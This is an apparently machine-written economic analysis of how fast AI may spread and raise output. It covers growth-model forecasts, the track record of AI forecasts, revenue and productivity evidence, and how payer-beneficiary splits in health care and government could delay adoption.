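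Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied this reasoning to American history. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti credit automation with about half of past growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises one result of their simulations of the future as output only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

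Critics accept the mechanism but dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a rival model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that human checking is the final weak link, so leaving even 1% of work to people would hold back explosive growth. In the formula, though, a 1% share that never improves still allows output to grow a hundredfold, so a small remaining share can rule out infinite growth without slowing the next decade much.

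These forecasts depend mainly on how fast the weak links disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to arrive late because the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth accelerates.

### Do any of these forecasts include payment splits?

None of the forecasts treats a split between who pays for AI and who benefits as a separate cause of slow adoption. In the growth models, people keep doing a task because machines cannot yet do it well enough. The models leave out cases such as a hospital that could already automate a task but declines because an insurer would keep the savings.

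Narayanan and Kapoor's framework can accommodate a split between who pays and who benefits, since changing payment rules needs collective action. But they mostly describe other barriers, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) summarises as the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. Advocates of fast spread write about labour and physical production, and hardly discuss who pays.

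The omission matters because a split behaves differently from the obstacles they do discuss. People learn to use a tool over time, so a learning barrier shrinks even if nobody intervenes. But a manager who turns down software because it loses money will keep turning it down for as long as it does. A change in one fee can then reverse that decision at thousands of hospitals at once. A forecaster who treats splits as part of a general slowness will expect adoption to rise smoothly, whereas splits could produce long periods of little growth and sudden jumps.

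### What does a late sector cost the whole economy?

Suppose AI's full gains would arrive evenly over ten years, but sectors that make up 30% of the economy run two years late. Two years is a reasonable guess at a delay that money can remove, because the HITECH subsidies led hospitals to buy electronic records roughly two years sooner.

If the sectors' outputs simply add up, the economy after the second year is short by 30% of two years' progress. Two years' progress is 20% of the full gain, so the shortfall is 6% of the full gain, equivalent to the whole economy running seven months late. The gap closes by year twelve.

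If output needs every sector in fixed proportion, as a car needs four wheels, the late sectors delay the whole economy by two years, and the shortfall is 20% of the full gain. The size of the late sectors then makes no difference, because even 1% of the economy could delay the rest.

A permanent block costs 30% of the gain if sectors add up, and all of it if they combine in fixed proportion.

The 30% figure overstates the share of GDP produced by sectors where splits are common. In the American national accounts, health care and social assistance produces roughly 8% of GDP and government roughly 11%, or 19% together. Total health spending is about 18% of GDP because it also includes drugs, equipment and insurance. Adding government's 11% to that gives nearly 30%, with some double counting of public hospitals. Splits also affect only part of either sector. A hospital that buys an AI scribe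 keeps most of the benefit, and an agency that speeds up its own paperwork may keep some. If half of the 19% has a serious split, the affected share is nearer 10% of GDP.

The table's middle case uses the formula above, assumes that the full gain would double productivity, and measures the delay halfway through the ten years.

| Share of the economy affected | What happens to it | Loss if sectors add up | Loss in the middle case | Loss in fixed proportion |
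|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Two years late | 6% | 7% | 20% |
| 19% (health and government) | Two years late | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% (half of them) | Two years late | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 30% | Permanent block | 30% | 46% | 100% |
| 19% | Permanent block | 19% | 32% | 100% |
| 10% | Permanent block | 10% | 18% | 100% |

The fixed-proportion column is an extreme case, because people can travel less, keep their old records or wait for an appointment while the rest of the economy grows. The middle case is closer to how economists model such substitution. In that case, a forecaster who ignored a two-year delay in health and government would make a small error.

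Permanent blocks matter much more, and increasingly so as AI improves. If 19% of the economy stood still while AI raised productivity tenfold in the rest, output would rise 3.7-fold instead of tenfold, a loss of 70% of the gain. However good AI became in other sectors, output could never exceed about 5.3 times its starting level. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that ceiling in just over six years.

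These ceilings are too low because workers would move between sectors. If workers no longer needed elsewhere could take jobs in the blocked sectors, output in the tenfold case would rise about fivefold. If hospitals refused to automate, an economy could staff them heavily, as many rich countries have done in response to slow productivity growth in care.

### How have forecasts of AI fared?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

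| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
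| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

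The forecast errors shrink as the measure moves from the laboratory towards the economy. Forecasters were off by years on test scores and by some months on revenue. They were off by 1.7 percentage points on work tasks, although that is a relative error of over 40%, and they were roughly right about GDP. If AI spreads slowly, we would expect this pattern. But "no large effect yet" was an easy forecast to get right, since even a boost of half a percentage point would have fit it. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and has long argued that AI is moving fast.

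The forecasting record should make forecasters less confident about any ceiling on AI capability. It is little help in judging whether hospitals will adopt AI two years late or ten, because nobody has scored forecasts of how deeply institutions use AI.

### Does revenue show deep use?

Revenue is harder to inflate than survey answers because customers have to pay. The price of a given AI capability was also falling as AI companies' sales grew, so use must have grown even faster than sales. Todd notes that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of unusually fast progress, the figure for the leading company at that point was $38 billion.

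But relatively few heavy users can produce a great deal of revenue. In April 2026, the software company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on one AI coding tool, a rate of about $10,300 a year. Ten million developers at that rate would account for the whole $100 billion, and the world has considerably more developers. Actual revenue comes from a broader mix of users, including millions of consumer subscribers, but it could reach its present level with hospitals and public agencies contributing very little.

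AI companies can earn high revenue even if most firms use AI little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI companies had grown extremely fast while most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Some of the spending also comes from a split between user and payer that speeds up use, in which staff choose expensive models because their employer pays.

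Revenue can also understate heavy use of AI. A hospital may pay a scribe company that passes only a small part of its income to the developer of the underlying model, and free chatbots earn little. A better measure would be the share of a sector's work that people do with AI, or that AI does alone. The 5.7% figure for work tasks comes closest, but it covers the whole economy and counts a task whether AI helped for a minute or did nearly all of it.

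### What has AI added to output?

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, separated AI's effect on spending from its effect on productivity. He ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households spend more, the increase was about 0.6%.

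These gains come from building AI and from owning shares in it. They would have appeared even if no hospital or agency had ever used a model, so they aren't evidence for or against diffusion. Furman thinks higher productivity is also beginning to show, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and left them out of the estimate. The model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year if the boom and the share gains vanished.

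According to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman guessed in July that AI had contributed about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Furman is optimistic because he thinks most of the gain has yet to arrive. Perhaps one firm in ten has worked out how to use AI and gained substantially. Most have barely started, and others are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it. Economists call this dip before a rise a J-curve. Like Furman, Carollo and colleagues expect large effects later but are cautious about AI's effect so far, because American productivity growth picked up before generative AI had spread.

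Neither analysis shows how much split incentives have held output back. Total gains are so small that a split could have reduced output by at most a fraction of a percentage point so far.

### Ways around a split

A split that blocks one buyer need not block the technology, because others may deliver the same service.

Falling prices will probably resolve many splits in office work, where the main obstacle is that no single department gains enough to pay. But they cannot help a buyer that would lose more income by adopting AI than it would save.

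New entrants, such as the companies in Medicare's ACCESS programme, have no existing income for AI to displace. Better AI makes entry easier, since a start-up that once needed a large clinical staff may need only a few supervisors. Existing providers can therefore hold back to protect their income without stopping the spread of AI, unless the law reserves the work or the payment for them. That exception is broad, because a company cannot prescribe without a licence or bill Medicare for a service that Medicare has not decided to cover.

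Government agencies face less competitive pressure to adopt AI. A person who wants a disability benefit cannot apply to a rival agency with better software, so an agency that has no money for AI does not lose applicants. But if applicants use AI to write more and longer claims, the agency may have to automate to keep up, as insurers did with providers' requests for approval.

Consumers can also go around an institution. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't need approval from a hospital's budget committee, and the doctor who loses the visit can't block the choice. But insured patients also face a split between who pays and who benefits. Suppose a visit costs $100, of which the patient pays $30 and the insurer pays $70. A chatbot subscription that costs $240 a year and avoids four visits saves $400 in total, but only $120 of that goes to the patient, who loses $120 unless the time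 saved is worth at least that much. Free chatbots solve this problem, but they leave the patient without a prescription, a scan or anyone responsible for a mistake.

Of these frictions, the official rulemaking calendar seems the hardest for more capable AI to remove. Medicare proposes its prices each summer, takes public comments for 60 days, publishes final prices in the autumn and applies them from January. A tool that first works in August 2026 has missed the 2027 round, so the earliest ordinary payment change for it would take effect in January 2028, 17 months later. At the rate of decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the cost of the underlying AI would fall about 10- to 26-fold in that time, so Medicare's price could be badly out of date when it takes effect.

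AI could help officials draft rules and read comments, but the larger delay is political, because every new price makes somebody poorer. As AI replaces more paid work, providers resist more and the payer could save more. Which side wins depends on politics, so forecasters can't predict it from trends in test scores or the history of electricity.

Competition creates another gap between use and output. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in fields such as law, gains from AI can feed an arms race that produces little for society. American medical billing fits this description closely, and AI may spread through it very quickly without making patients any healthier.

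### Separate forecasts for capability, access, depth and output

A single date for when AI "arrives" hides these differences, so each stage deserves its own forecast.

AI capabilities will probably continue to beat typical expectations for the next two years. Todd's rule of thumb, that something a company leader promises in six months will take six to 18, is a reasonable starting point. The split between who pays and who benefits has little effect on general models, because demand from the whole economy funds them. But it could hold back specialised products, such as software that adjusts prescriptions on its own, because a developer has little reason to take a product through trials if nobody will pay for its use.

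Individuals will continue to get access to new models soon after release, and employers will follow slightly more slowly. The share of American employers that report using AI rose from 19.8% in spring 2026 to 24.6% in early October. At that pace, about half would use it by 2029. Splits between who pays and who benefits should have little effect on this measure, since a firm counts as a user after buying a single subscription, and adoption in health care is already close to the average.

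**Depth of use.** Todd's forecast that AI will assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027 is plausible, and it would mean roughly a doubling in two years. Progress will be uneven:

- Tools whose buyer keeps the gain, such as coding assistants and billing software, will run well ahead of that average.
- Tools whose buyer keeps a small share will run perhaps a year or two behind, and less where prices fall fast.
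- Tools that replace paid visits will wait for new rules or new entrants. At the end of 2028, software that adjusts treatment without a visit will probably reach fewer than one in ten of the Americans who could benefit from it, and many of those will belong to integrated systems or programmes like ACCESS.

The last of these is the least certain, because a single decision by Medicare or a large insurer could prove it too low.

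If Furman is right and productivity growth rises by one percentage point, output will be about 10% higher after ten years than otherwise. A two-year delay in adoption across health and government would reduce that gain by about 0.4% of GDP while it lasted, and a permanent block in both would reduce it by about 2% of GDP. The uncertainty about AI's total effect is far larger than either figure. A permanent block would matter more in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where growth of 13% a year doubles the economy in less than six years. It would remove about a third of the gain from that doubling and a larger share of each later gain.
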